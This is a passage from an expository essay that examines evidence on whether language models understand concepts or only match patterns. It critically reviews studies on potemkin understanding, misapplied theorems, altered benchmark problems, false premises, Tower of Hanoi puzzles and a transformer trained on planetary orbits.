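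The potemkin rate is meant to be the share of these answers that were wrong, counting only concepts that the model had defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The first figure does not mean that 55% of the answers were wrong. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, and Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification so that 1 would stand for guessing. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27% of the answers were wrong. It is easy to halve all three figures by mistake, but they doubled only the first, so the models did get about 40% of the generation and editing tasks wrong. (The version in the conference proceedings prints 0.44 as the overall rate for classification, but the rates it gives for the seven models average 0.55.)

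These are high error rates for systems that had just given correct definitions. How much we can infer from them about understanding depends on the tasks, which were very different in the three fields.

The models made the most classification errors in psychology, where they were wrong on 31% to 41% of the examples. The examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists. If the psychologists split two to one on a post, a model that sided with the minority would be marked wrong even though it may have understood the bias. In game theory, where the answers are much less a matter of opinion, the error rates were between 9% and 27%. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among the seven, had the lowest rate.

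But DeepSeek-R1 also failed half of the editing tasks in game theory. Each model had about 90 of these, and a program marked them. That failure rate is probably the most worrying result for anyone interested in theories, because the concepts have exact definitions and the tasks require the model to identify what would make a definition true or false.

The generation results are harder to interpret. Each model produced only one example per concept, and an answer could fail by breaking a constraint unrelated to the concept, such as a rule against repeating a number, so a failure did not always show that the model misunderstood the concept. At least one constraint was impossible to meet if read literally. About half of the prompts for symmetric games were supposed to require that all the numbers in the combined payoff matrix be different, but in a symmetric game, two players who choose the same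 action must receive the same payoff. This could have affected at most seven of the 224 answers.

A bigger problem is that nobody gave people the same tasks. Critics have objected that people also memorise definitions they can't use, and plenty of evidence shows physics students doing this. If people who can define a concept often misapply it, then a correct definition doesn't show understanding in people either, and the experiment doesn't show that models misunderstand in a different way. Mancoridis and colleagues do give examples of mistakes that a person who knew the concept would be very unlikely to make, and "Old man" as a five-syllable line is a convincing one. But they chose these examples as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how much of the 27% or the 40% is peculiar to machines.

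Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They grant that we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until we have seen the student apply it a few times. So they ran a simulation in which the keystone set also included up to four classification questions, and counted a model as understanding a concept if it then answered ten more correctly. This measure rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with the four extra questions, which they call a modest gain. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard. A solver with an independent 91% chance of getting each question right would meet it only 39% of the time. The rise could also be evidence that a few application questions make an exam considerably more informative, as in the invented example above.

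### Whether a model agrees with itself

A model that misapplies a concept may have a consistent but wrong idea of it, or several conflicting ideas that it uses at different times. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce true and false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they asked each model whether each of its own examples was a true instance. A model contradicts itself if, for example, it offers "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) and later denies that they are one.

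They doubled these scores too, so that 0 means no contradictions and 1 is what guessing would give. The average was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves on about 11% of the examples. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, slightly worse than guessing.

The reasoning models did much better. o3-mini, which did well on Halliday and Resnick's textbook problems, scored only 0.03, meaning it contradicted itself on between 1% and 2% of its examples. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04, compared with 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from.

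These low scores make it hard to accept the general conclusion that potemkins come from conflicting ideas inside the models. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself, but it still got about 24% of the classification questions and 52% of the editing tasks wrong. Either it had consistent misunderstandings, or many of its errors had other causes, such as disputable labels or difficulty with the format. A low score also doesn't prove understanding, because a model that always offers the same stock examples will recognise them, and a model with a consistently wrong idea of a concept will still agree with itself.

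The second automated test produced the highest figure in the paper. A model first answered a question from MMLU, a collection of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. If it was right, it wrote five more questions about the same concept, answered them, and wrote a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then graded the answers, and the researchers counted a potemkin whenever it rejected an answer that was supposed to be right or accepted one that was supposed to be wrong. The rate was 0.62 after doubling, so about 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones.

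Mancoridis and colleagues describe this as a lower bound on the true rate. If the model rejects its own answer, it misunderstood the concept either when it answered, if the answer was wrong, or when it graded, if the answer was right. The method does not count mistakes that the model then approves, so the true rate should be higher.

The paper's own example is a mistake in judging an answer. Claude Sonnet 4, which is not in the paper's table of results, wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather and another's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answered that the two people were third cousins, then marked this answer as incorrect. The answer was correct, because people whose great-grandparents were siblings are third cousins.

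The argument for a lower bound works only if every unexpected grade reflects misunderstanding, and some probably don't. The judge was instructed to accept an answer only if it was completely correct, including the reasoning, so a strict judge could reject a good answer over a small flaw in the explanation. A model could also try to insert an error, fail, and then rightly accept the unchanged answer, which the procedure would count as a potemkin. These explanations are hard to dismiss because o3-mini's rate on this test was 0.66, slightly above the average, although it almost never contradicted itself on the other test. A correct answer to one multiple-choice question is also not a keystone for people, because they can guess it one time in four when there are four options.

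Newer models can be poor judges as well. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on definitions from an international standard and on versions that a program had falsified by deleting a phrase or replacing key words. All five were much better at spotting the false definitions than at accepting the true ones. Most tended to look for reasons to reject a definition, or even make them up, but Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed a problem and accepted the definition anyway.

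Ejaz and colleagues expected the models to accept nearly all of the true definitions, which were probably in their training data. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, since a one-line definition in a standard can leave out a lot. But if a model tends to reject correct statements for whatever reason, an automated test that uses it as a judge will find potemkins where there are none.

### Theorems without their conditions

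In mathematics and physics, using a concept usually means applying a theorem or a law, and these hold only under certain conditions. For two numbers a and b that are not negative, for example, the average is at least as large as the square root of their product:

(a + b)/2 ≥ √(ab).

A solver can state the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means correctly and still apply it to two negative numbers, where it is false. For −1 and −4, the average is −2.5, which is less than 2, the square root of their product. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same kind of mistake in the exploding projectile problem.

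In *CORE*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for this gap with exercises from a Chinese algebra textbook, which they translated into English to make it less likely that models had seen them. When GPT-4o failed an exercise because of a conceptual error, they asked it to describe the concept, and in most cases it did so accurately. For example, it correctly stated the rational root theorem: if a polynomial with whole-number coefficients has a root p/q in lowest terms, then p divides the constant term and q divides the leading coefficient. But the numerator and denominator were swapped in the exercise, and GPT-4o had judged it as if they were in their usual places.

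Gao and colleagues asked for the concept only after a model had failed, so their results can't show how common the gap between defining and applying a concept is. They do show that training can reduce it. They trained several small models on quizzes written to test particular concepts, in some cases showing a model the relevant definition during training when all its attempts had failed. When tested without the definitions, one model improved by up to 9.3% on the textbook exercises and up to 9.6% on a separate test of applying theorems. So at least some of the gap comes from how developers train models, and it may shrink as they change their methods.

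*Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) reports that the wording of a problem can lead a model to use a theorem before checking that it applies. The words "right triangle", for example, often led models to use Pythagoras's theorem on a triangle with no right angle. The models also had trouble matching the parts of a theorem to the parts of a diagram. For instance, they could recall that a tangent to a circle is perpendicular to the radius, but could not reliably work out which line in the problem was the radius.

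Even a hint can lead a model to misapply a theorem. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave models the most frequently used theorems as hints on 40 problems, and one or two hints tended to lower the accuracy of weaker models such as o3-mini. On one problem, o3-mini had started well with a substitution that used the expression's symmetry. When it received an irrelevant theorem about averages, it dropped this approach and applied the inequality between the average and the square root without justifying it. A student who understood the inequality would have seen that the hint didn't help here, though many students would also assume that an examiner's hint must be relevant.

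More recent studies suggest that models still have trouble with conditions. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) classified models' errors and found that applying an inappropriate theorem was the most frequent. Ignoring or misreading the conditions in the problem was also common. *Re²Math* (2026) tested whether models could find a published theorem to support a step in a research-level proof. Some of the theorems they found were true but unusable because their assumptions did not match. Neither result shows how often models go wrong overall. As models improve, they could make fewer errors of every kind, even if misapplying theorems remained the most common.

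*MathAdv* (2026) shows that a model can be much better at explaining theorems than at judging whether their proofs are valid. The test used odd-looking theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. For example, Lean's standard library defines any number divided by zero as zero, which makes some statements provable that no textbook would contain. GPT-5.5 got full marks for explaining what such theorems meant and how the trick worked, but it was right only 58% of the time when asked whether the code would pass the computer's check. DeepSeek-V4-Pro explained the theorems almost as well but was right only 4% of the time. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro was probably rejecting nearly all of the theorems because they looked wrong.

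### Impossible beams

The seven models in the potemkin experiment date from 2024 and the first weeks of 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of it with models from late 2026. The closest recent test is Yang and Wang's *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (October 2026), which tested 12 models on problems about steel beams under load and spinning disks. A beam collapses above a certain load and a disk bursts above a certain speed. In half of the problems, the stated load or speed was beyond that limit, so part of the requested answer did not exist. Along with their answers, the models had to give a status of "solved" or "cannot solve".

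Yang and Wang measured how far each problem was from the limit by

m = d/c − 1,

where d is the stated load or speed and c is the largest possible one. In one problem the beam would collapse at a load factor of 1.701, and the stated factor was 2.211, so m was about 0.30, or 30% too much. They also asked each model separately to calculate c. This is a better design than asking for a definition, because it shows whether a model that misses an impossible problem could have done the calculation needed to detect it.

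The best models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, rejected all 70 impossible problems, including some only 0.01% beyond the limit, and none of the 70 possible ones. GPT-6-Astra got one problem wrong.

Three other models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, rejected at most two of the 20 impossible beams in the main set, although they could calculate the limits with typical errors of 0.014% or less. They accepted an impossible beam or disk in 74 replies. Of these, 27 contained either a statement that the load or speed was beyond the limit or a calculated limit below it, but still reported the problem as solved. In 29 others, the answers fitted a changed version of the problem, such as a beam with a stronger section over its middle support.

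The problem's wording may partly explain this. The original text didn't say which of two sections determined the beam's strength at that support, and if it was the stronger one, only six of the 20 beams would have been impossible. But when Yang and Wang stated the rule, Claude Opus 5 still rejected only four of the 20. Three of the four quantities requested for each beam also had correct values even beyond collapse, so a model might have reported "solved" because it had solved most of the problem.

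Yang and Wang then wrote new problems in which they stated the rule for the support and said the numbers were exact. They also asked, in a separate query, only whether the beam could carry the load or the disk could reach the speed. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible design they received in this form, including ones they had accepted when asked for a full answer, and rejected no possible ones.

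By the strict definition, a model that can calculate a limit and then accepts a beam beyond it has potemkin understanding. But these two models could tell that the beams were impossible, and didn't act on it when asked to fill in an answer. Exercises normally have answers, and a model trained on them may have learned to supply one. The same could be true of some failures in the potemkin experiment, where nobody asked the models directly whether their answers satisfied the definitions they had just given. Yang and Wang recommend testing separately whether a model recognizes an impossible problem and whether it declines to answer, since rewording the instructions about when to decline helped on the original beams but not consistently on the new ones.

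## Exercises with changed wording, numbers, rules or premises

An altered exercise is a known exercise whose wording, numbers, rules or premises a tester has changed. Yang and Wang, for example, made an ordinary problem impossible by raising the load on a beam. A solver that uses the theory should respond to changes that affect the solution and ignore those that don't. In the oscillator exercise, calling the particle an ion instead of a bead makes no difference, but adding a λx⁴ term to the potential does. A solver that relies on resemblance may make a mistake when the name changes and overlook the new term.

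A solver that gives the original's correct answer to an altered exercise has probably recognised the original and missed the change. Other wrong answers are less informative, because an arithmetic slip could produce almost any number.

### New wording and new numbers

The best-known test of this kind starts from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template in 50 ways. In one problem, a phone booth charges $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. Different prices give a different answer by the same method.

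The researchers also wrote harder versions with two extra conditions, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models they tested.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
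| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. The results for new names and numbers are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o's score barely dropped, and o1-preview's dropped by about three questions out of 100. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues grant that the drops they measured are not statistically significant under the test that some other researchers prefer.

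Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, 2026) repeated the experiment on 20 of the models. A model that fails one version of a problem will probably fail many of the other 49, so 5,000 answers contain much less information than they seem to. After allowing for this, they found a significant change in only eight models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and correcting for that removed the effect in four of the eight. One model, phi-2, no longer showed a drop when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues concluded that only two of the models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns. However, all 20 models were small, and none was recent.

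The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. o1-mini subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185, although their size doesn't affect the count.

Other clauses were less clear. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them. The intended answer ignores the donation, but exercises seldom contain irrelevant information, so a sensible pupil might assume that the donation mattered. Mirzadeh and colleagues remark that the results of a pupil with real mathematical understanding wouldn't vary so much from one version of a problem to the next, but they compared the models only with one another.

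These scores are from 2024 models. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer model settings, including o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Their scores fell by an average of 1.2 percentage points on paraphrased GSM8K problems and 2.4 points on the GSM-Symbolic versions. GPT-5 with medium reasoning lost 0.1 and 1.3 points. The gap has nearly closed on problems of this kind. It has also narrowed for irrelevant information. GPT-5 lost 3.8 points on GSM-Plus, which mixes irrelevant sentences with other changes.

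The researchers' own versions kept the numbers and the answer but changed the story, so a problem about a spreading plague might become one about a spreading rumour. On average, the models scored 4.0 points lower on these versions. When the researchers changed the story in problems from GSM-Plus, scores fell by 13.5 points on average, and GPT-5.1's fell by 18.4.

Some of that loss has nothing to do with understanding. Singh and colleagues first tested each new version on three older models and discarded many of the versions that all three solved. They did not filter the original problems this way, so the new set was bound to be somewhat harder. Some new versions also need an extra step. In one, a shopper with $1,100 keeps 1% of her money as change, so the solver has to calculate the $11 that a simpler version would give directly.

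Rewording can also make a problem easier. In one original problem, the solver must calculate how much Watson earned in April from his daily hours and a weekly bonus, without being told how many weeks to count. Models did better on a version that specified four weeks.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled the text of problems from the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, without changing the mathematics. They used 13 methods, such as reversing the order of the words, and nearly always told the model how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while some smaller open models lost about half their accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text. On one set of problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth in rows and 65%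 when it ran up and down in columns. The mathematics was the same, so the model evidently had trouble reading the columns.

Newer models still do worse on some changed questions. According to *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 in its reasoning mode lost almost 15 points when the questions contained typing errors, more than any other leading system in the test. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could predict what a short computer program would output. GPT-5.2 was right 99% of the time on the original inputs but lost 19.5 points when the researchers changed them. However, a new input can make the question harder. For example, the output of a program that returns the first item of a list is easy to predict, unless the list is empty and the program crashes.

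### How much of a score is recall

If a model has memorised a test, its score should fall when the questions change, so testers also use altered exercises to measure contamination. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) did this with 100 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice collection that Mancoridis and colleagues used. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and a second version that described things indirectly, as one might call the Treaty of Versailles "the treaty that Germany signed in the Hall of Mirrors in 1919".

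Across six older models, average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. The paraphrases are the fairer test, because an indirect question requires extra knowledge to work out what it refers to. Results varied widely between models. Qwen3-235B fell from 83% to 70% on the paraphrases, while GPT-4o rose from 59% to 68% on paraphrases it had written.

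These numbers are too unreliable for a precise estimate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests a fault in the marking. The average loss on the indirect versions also differs between two of the paper's tables, at 7.0 points in one and 11.5 in the other.

Reddy and Karmakar also searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found close matches, with the correct answer, for 13.8% of them. They put the benefit to the models at about four percentage points. But they got this figure by multiplying the accuracy, the share of questions found online and a fixed factor of 0.4:

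0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04.

The result depends on the assumed 0.4, so it does not measure how much the models gained.

Their third method gives better evidence of memorisation. They hid one of the wrong options in each question and asked each model to supply it. On average, the models reproduced the exact wording 14% of the time. Some hidden options are easy to guess, such as the missing one in a list that runs 2, 4, 8, but a solver who had never seen the question would usually have little basis for guessing the hidden option.

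Singh and colleagues found further signs of recall while checking their new problems. In some versions, the numbers had been changed by mistake, which made the original answer wrong, but all the models still gave it. They also altered questions from three collections outside school mathematics. Accuracy fell by about 5% on the 2022 collection, hardly at all on the 2024 one, and not at all on the one from November 2025. Memorisation would produce this pattern, because older questions have had more time to get into training data. But there were only three collections, and they also differed in subject and difficulty.

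### Changes that break the usual method

When only the numbers in an exercise change, the old method still works, so a solver that has memorised enough methods can cope. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctoral students rewrote 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection based on American high-school competitions. They wrote a simple variation of each problem, which the original method still solves, and a hard one, in which a small change makes that method fail.

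In one original exercise, ten people sit at a round table and someone picks three of them at random to give a presentation. What is the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten. Ten of these trios are consecutive, one for each person in the middle, so the probability is 10/120 = 1/12.

In the hard variation, the three people present in a particular order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still sit together, which has probability 1/12, but now the second presenter must be in the middle. Only two of their six orders allow this, so the probability is 1/12 × 2/6 = 1/36. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in only half of 20 attempts. In about three of its ten failures, it reduced the new condition to the old one, that the three sit together, and answered 1/12.

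The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 18 models in the study.

| Model | Original | Simple variation | Hard variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The simple variations made no real difference to the two reasoning models' scores, but each scored about 15 points lower on the hard ones. Huang and colleagues meant the hard problems to need more advanced skills, so a solver who understood the mathematics might also do worse on them. They read 20 of o1-mini's mistakes and attributed 40% to applying the original problem's method where it no longer worked. If that share held for all of its roughly 60 wrong answers, such mistakes would account for about 24 of the 279 problems, or 9%. Twenty mistakes are too few for a firm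 estimate, but this analysis is more informative than the overall drop because it separates misapplied methods from ordinary difficulty.

Showing a model the original problem with its solution could make it do worse on the changed version, since it sometimes copied the method without accounting for the change. Singh found that students do this too in quantum mechanics.

The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models have since come close to the maximum score on ordinary MATH problems. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro in first place at 96.4% in January, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. But a high score on the original problems doesn't show how those models would do on the hard variations, since o1-mini scored 94% on the originals and 78% on the variations.

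### Changed rules

A tester can also keep the exercise and change a rule that people take for granted. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 = 89. In base nine, a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. The right-hand column is 7 + 2, which is nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which is nine again, so the answer is 100. A solver that answers 89 has ignored the changed rule and used the digit 9, which doesn't exist in base nine.

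In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models sums like this in several bases. GPT-4 was nearly perfect in base 10 and much worse in base 9. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rarely used. The method of carrying is the same in every base, so this pattern suggests the model depended on having seen similar sums. The researchers also had the models count upwards in each base, to check that they had understood the instruction.

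Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) later tested OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*. Its score on GSM8K problems fell from 82.0% to 25.6% when they rewrote the problems in base two or with longer or decimal numbers. They pooled these changes, so the result doesn't show how much of the loss came from the new base. Binary also makes numbers longer (300 becomes 100101100), which leaves more digits to get wrong.

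OLMo 2's training data are public, so Li and colleagues could search them for the sources of its mistakes. When asked how often one fruit appeared in a list, the model wrote "appearing 5 times", but the right count was higher. They found that "appearing 5" was a common phrase in the training text, so the model seems to have repeated a familiar phrase instead of counting.

In another of their tasks, the result depended on the form of the test. The model had to put book titles into capitals, and then follow an unusual rule about the first letter of the last word. With the unusual rule, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 47.8% when the model answered directly, but rose from 26.7% to 53.1% when it wrote out its working.

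People would also lose accuracy under most of these changes. An accountant who adds easily in base ten would be slow and error-prone in base nine, but nobody would conclude that she doesn't understand addition. With time and paper, she could find the right answer, for instance by converting to base ten and back. Reasoning models' written working now serves a similar purpose to her paper, and GPT-4 in 2023 had much less of it.

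Recent models handle some changed rules well. In one of their 13 alterations, Golikov and colleagues redefined words, so that "most" meant "least", and all the models handled this type of change fairly well. *MathAdv* found that models had more trouble with Lean's unusual rule for dividing by zero.

In physics, a natural rule to change is a force law. The Sun pulls a planet at distance r with a force proportional to 1/r². For a circular orbit, this force must equal the planet's mass times v²/r, where v is its speed, and the orbital period T is 2πr/v. Combining these relations gives Kepler's third law, T² ∝ r³, so a planet four times as far from the Sun takes eight times as long to complete an orbit. If the force were instead proportional to 1/r³, the same steps would give T² ∝ r⁴, and the more distant planet would take 16 times as long.

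Suppose an exercise replaces gravity's inverse-square force with a 1/r³ force and asks how many times longer a planet's year would be if its circular orbit had four times the radius. A solver who had only memorised Kepler's law would answer eight. One who could repeat the derivation would answer 16, but might not notice that a slight push would now make the planet drift steadily inwards or outwards instead of wobbling around its old path. Asking whether such a solar system could last therefore tests more than the formula. Because the examiner supplies the force law, the exercise doesn't test whether a model can discover an unknown one by experiment.

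### Missing and false premises

An exercise asks for the area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 and one side of length 4. The other side must be 6, so the area is 24. If the examiner leaves out the side length, the area could be anything up to 25, and the right response is that the problem doesn't give enough information. If the examiner keeps the side length and adds that the diagonal is 5, no such rectangle exists, because a 4-by-6 rectangle has a diagonal of about 7.2. A solver that follows the usual steps will ignore the diagonal and answer 24.

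Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, gave two small reasoning models 164 problems from the AMC, another American school competition, each with an added premise that contradicted the rest. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B did not point out the contradiction in any of 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem. In 79% of its attempts, Qwen3.5-4B was still writing when it reached the limit on answer length.

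In a separate study of Qwen3.5-4B, Ishraq and colleagues found that the model detected contradictions less often in problems with more familiar text. They measured familiarity by how well the model could predict each word. Familiar text seems to have made the model more likely to miss the new premise, as one would expect from a solver that matches problems to remembered ones. But the correlation was weak, and problem length explained part of it.

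Schoolchildren show the same weakness. Around 1980, a teaching institute in Grenoble told 97 French primary-school pupils that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, and asked how old the captain was. Of these pupils, 76 combined the numbers and gave an age. Few can have believed that the number of animals determined the captain's age. They had learned that a problem in a mathematics lesson has an answer that can be worked out from the numbers given. The models that accepted impossible beams may have learned the same thing.

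The equivalent in mathematics is asking for a proof of a false statement. For example, a tester might ask for a proof that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from zero upwards. The claim is false because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41², but it looks convincing because the formula gives primes for every n from 0 to 39. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) turned problems from recent competitions into false statements and asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model in the test, accepted the false statement 29% of the time.

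A tester can also put an error in the working. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports an experiment in which models continued a partial solution that contained a mistake. Accuracy fell by 18% on average. Some models with three or four billion parameters lost more than half their accuracy, while GPT-5.2 lost 7% and a large Qwen model lost 3%. GPT-4o-mini tended to keep using the wrong value without comment. On this evidence, larger models are much better than small ones at finding errors in someone else's working, at least errors in calculation.

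The best recent models have closed the gap on some problems, such as Yang and Wang's impossible beams and disks. But each of those problems had a limit that the models could calculate and compare with the stated load or speed, and there is usually no such routine check for a false theorem.

### Longer versions of the same puzzle

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the third peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 onto it. If M(n) is the number of moves, M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. Since one disk takes one move, this gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. The same method moves three disks in seven moves and ten disks in 1,023.

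Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were still below their length limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The researchers, most of them at Apple, took these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

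Alex Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with the help of an Anthropic model. One of his objections was that the models had to list every move. At roughly ten tokens a move, a solution for ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens, and one for 15 disks takes about 330,000. The limit was 64,000, so no model could have written out a full solution for the tallest towers. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they wrote one. The program is arguably better evidence of understanding than the list, since it contains the general method for finding the moves.

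The limit doesn't explain why models failed with eight or ten disks, but small slips might. Suppose a solver knows the method and gets each move wrong with a probability of one in 1,000. It completes n disks without a mistake with probability

0.999^(2ⁿ − 1),

which is 88% for seven disks, 36% for ten and 2% for 12. The score collapses although the solver's grasp of the puzzle is the same throughout. This would also explain why supplying the method made no difference. It doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew, which remains the more interesting finding.

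Lawsen's other objection concerned a river-crossing puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, no solution exists, but the original test counted every failure to find one as a mistake. These puzzles were in effect accidental false-premise questions, and a model that correctly said there was no solution would have been marked wrong.

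Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. They still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when they could work through it in stages. The output limit therefore does not fully explain the Tower of Hanoi failures, and the earlier river-crossing results were not evidence of a failure to reason.

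School problems show a similar difference between weaker and stronger models. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added two conditions to their word problems, Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell by almost half, while o1-preview's rose slightly. Golikov and colleagues instead gave models several unrelated competition problems at once and marked only the last. All the open models did worse on that problem than when they received it alone, and the leading commercial models were less affected. The last problem was no harder than before, so the drop is evidence about how well a model keeps track of a long text, not about whether it knows the mathematics.

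### When the score does not fall

An unchanged score on altered exercises is often weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. If a model solves 95 of 100 original exercises and 95 of 100 altered ones, chance could still be hiding a real difference of about six percentage points. A solver can also handle many changes by using recipes. Even the hard version of the round-table problem is a standard exercise in a slightly later chapter, so a solver with a recipe for each version could get both right by noticing the words "in a specific order".

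Developers can also train models on altered exercises. The GSM-Symbolic templates have been public since 2024, and Singh and colleagues suggest using their method to produce training material. A model trained on such exercises may learn to check for changes in general, or only to expect the changes that testers usually make. Mirzadeh and colleagues found some evidence of the narrower kind of learning. After they trained a small model, Phi-3.5, on problems with one extra condition, it did slightly better on new problems of that kind but worse on problems with two extra conditions.

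An examiner can make this harder to prepare for by asking the solver where its own answer stops working. For n people at the round table, the method used for ten gives a probability of

n / [n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6] = 6 / [(n − 1)(n − 2)].

If three people are chosen at random from n people at a round table, one method for finding the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is to count the consecutive trios by the person in the middle. That gives n trios and a probability of 6/((n − 1)(n − 2)). The formula gives 1/12 for ten people and 1 for four, which is right because any three of four people at a round table sit in consecutive seats. For three people it gives 3, which is impossible for a probability. The method fails there because each choice of middle person gives the same trio, so it counts that trio three times.

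## Models trained on planetary orbits: accurate predictions with and without Newton's laws

When a commercial language model solves an orbit problem with a changed force law, it may have derived the answer or learned it from a lecture in its training data. Outsiders can't tell which, because they don't know what the training data contain. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small model from scratch on data they generate from a known law, so that they know exactly what it was trained on. If the data contain only the positions of planets, the model can't have copied Newton's law of gravitation from a textbook, so any sign of the law in its behaviour must come from what it learned about the motion.

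Planetary orbits are a good test case because two theories predict them about equally well. Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Newton later derived this from his inverse-square law of gravitation, and his theory also covers the tides, falling apples and the pull of planets on one another. A model that predicts orbits accurately could be using something like Kepler's theory, something like Newton's, or neither.

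### Near-perfect predictions

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and gave the model the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, so predicting the next position was like predicting the next word.

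The model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, so their squared errors added up to less than one ten-thousandth of the total variation in the positions. Even 100 steps ahead, the model's average squared error was roughly a thousand times smaller than that of a baseline that repeated the planet's last known position.

Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' tiny gravitational pull on one another, so every planet in the training data moved on an exact ellipse. A solver using only Kepler's laws could have predicted all the positions after working out how fast the planet was orbiting from the early part of its orbit.

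### Testing how a model extrapolates

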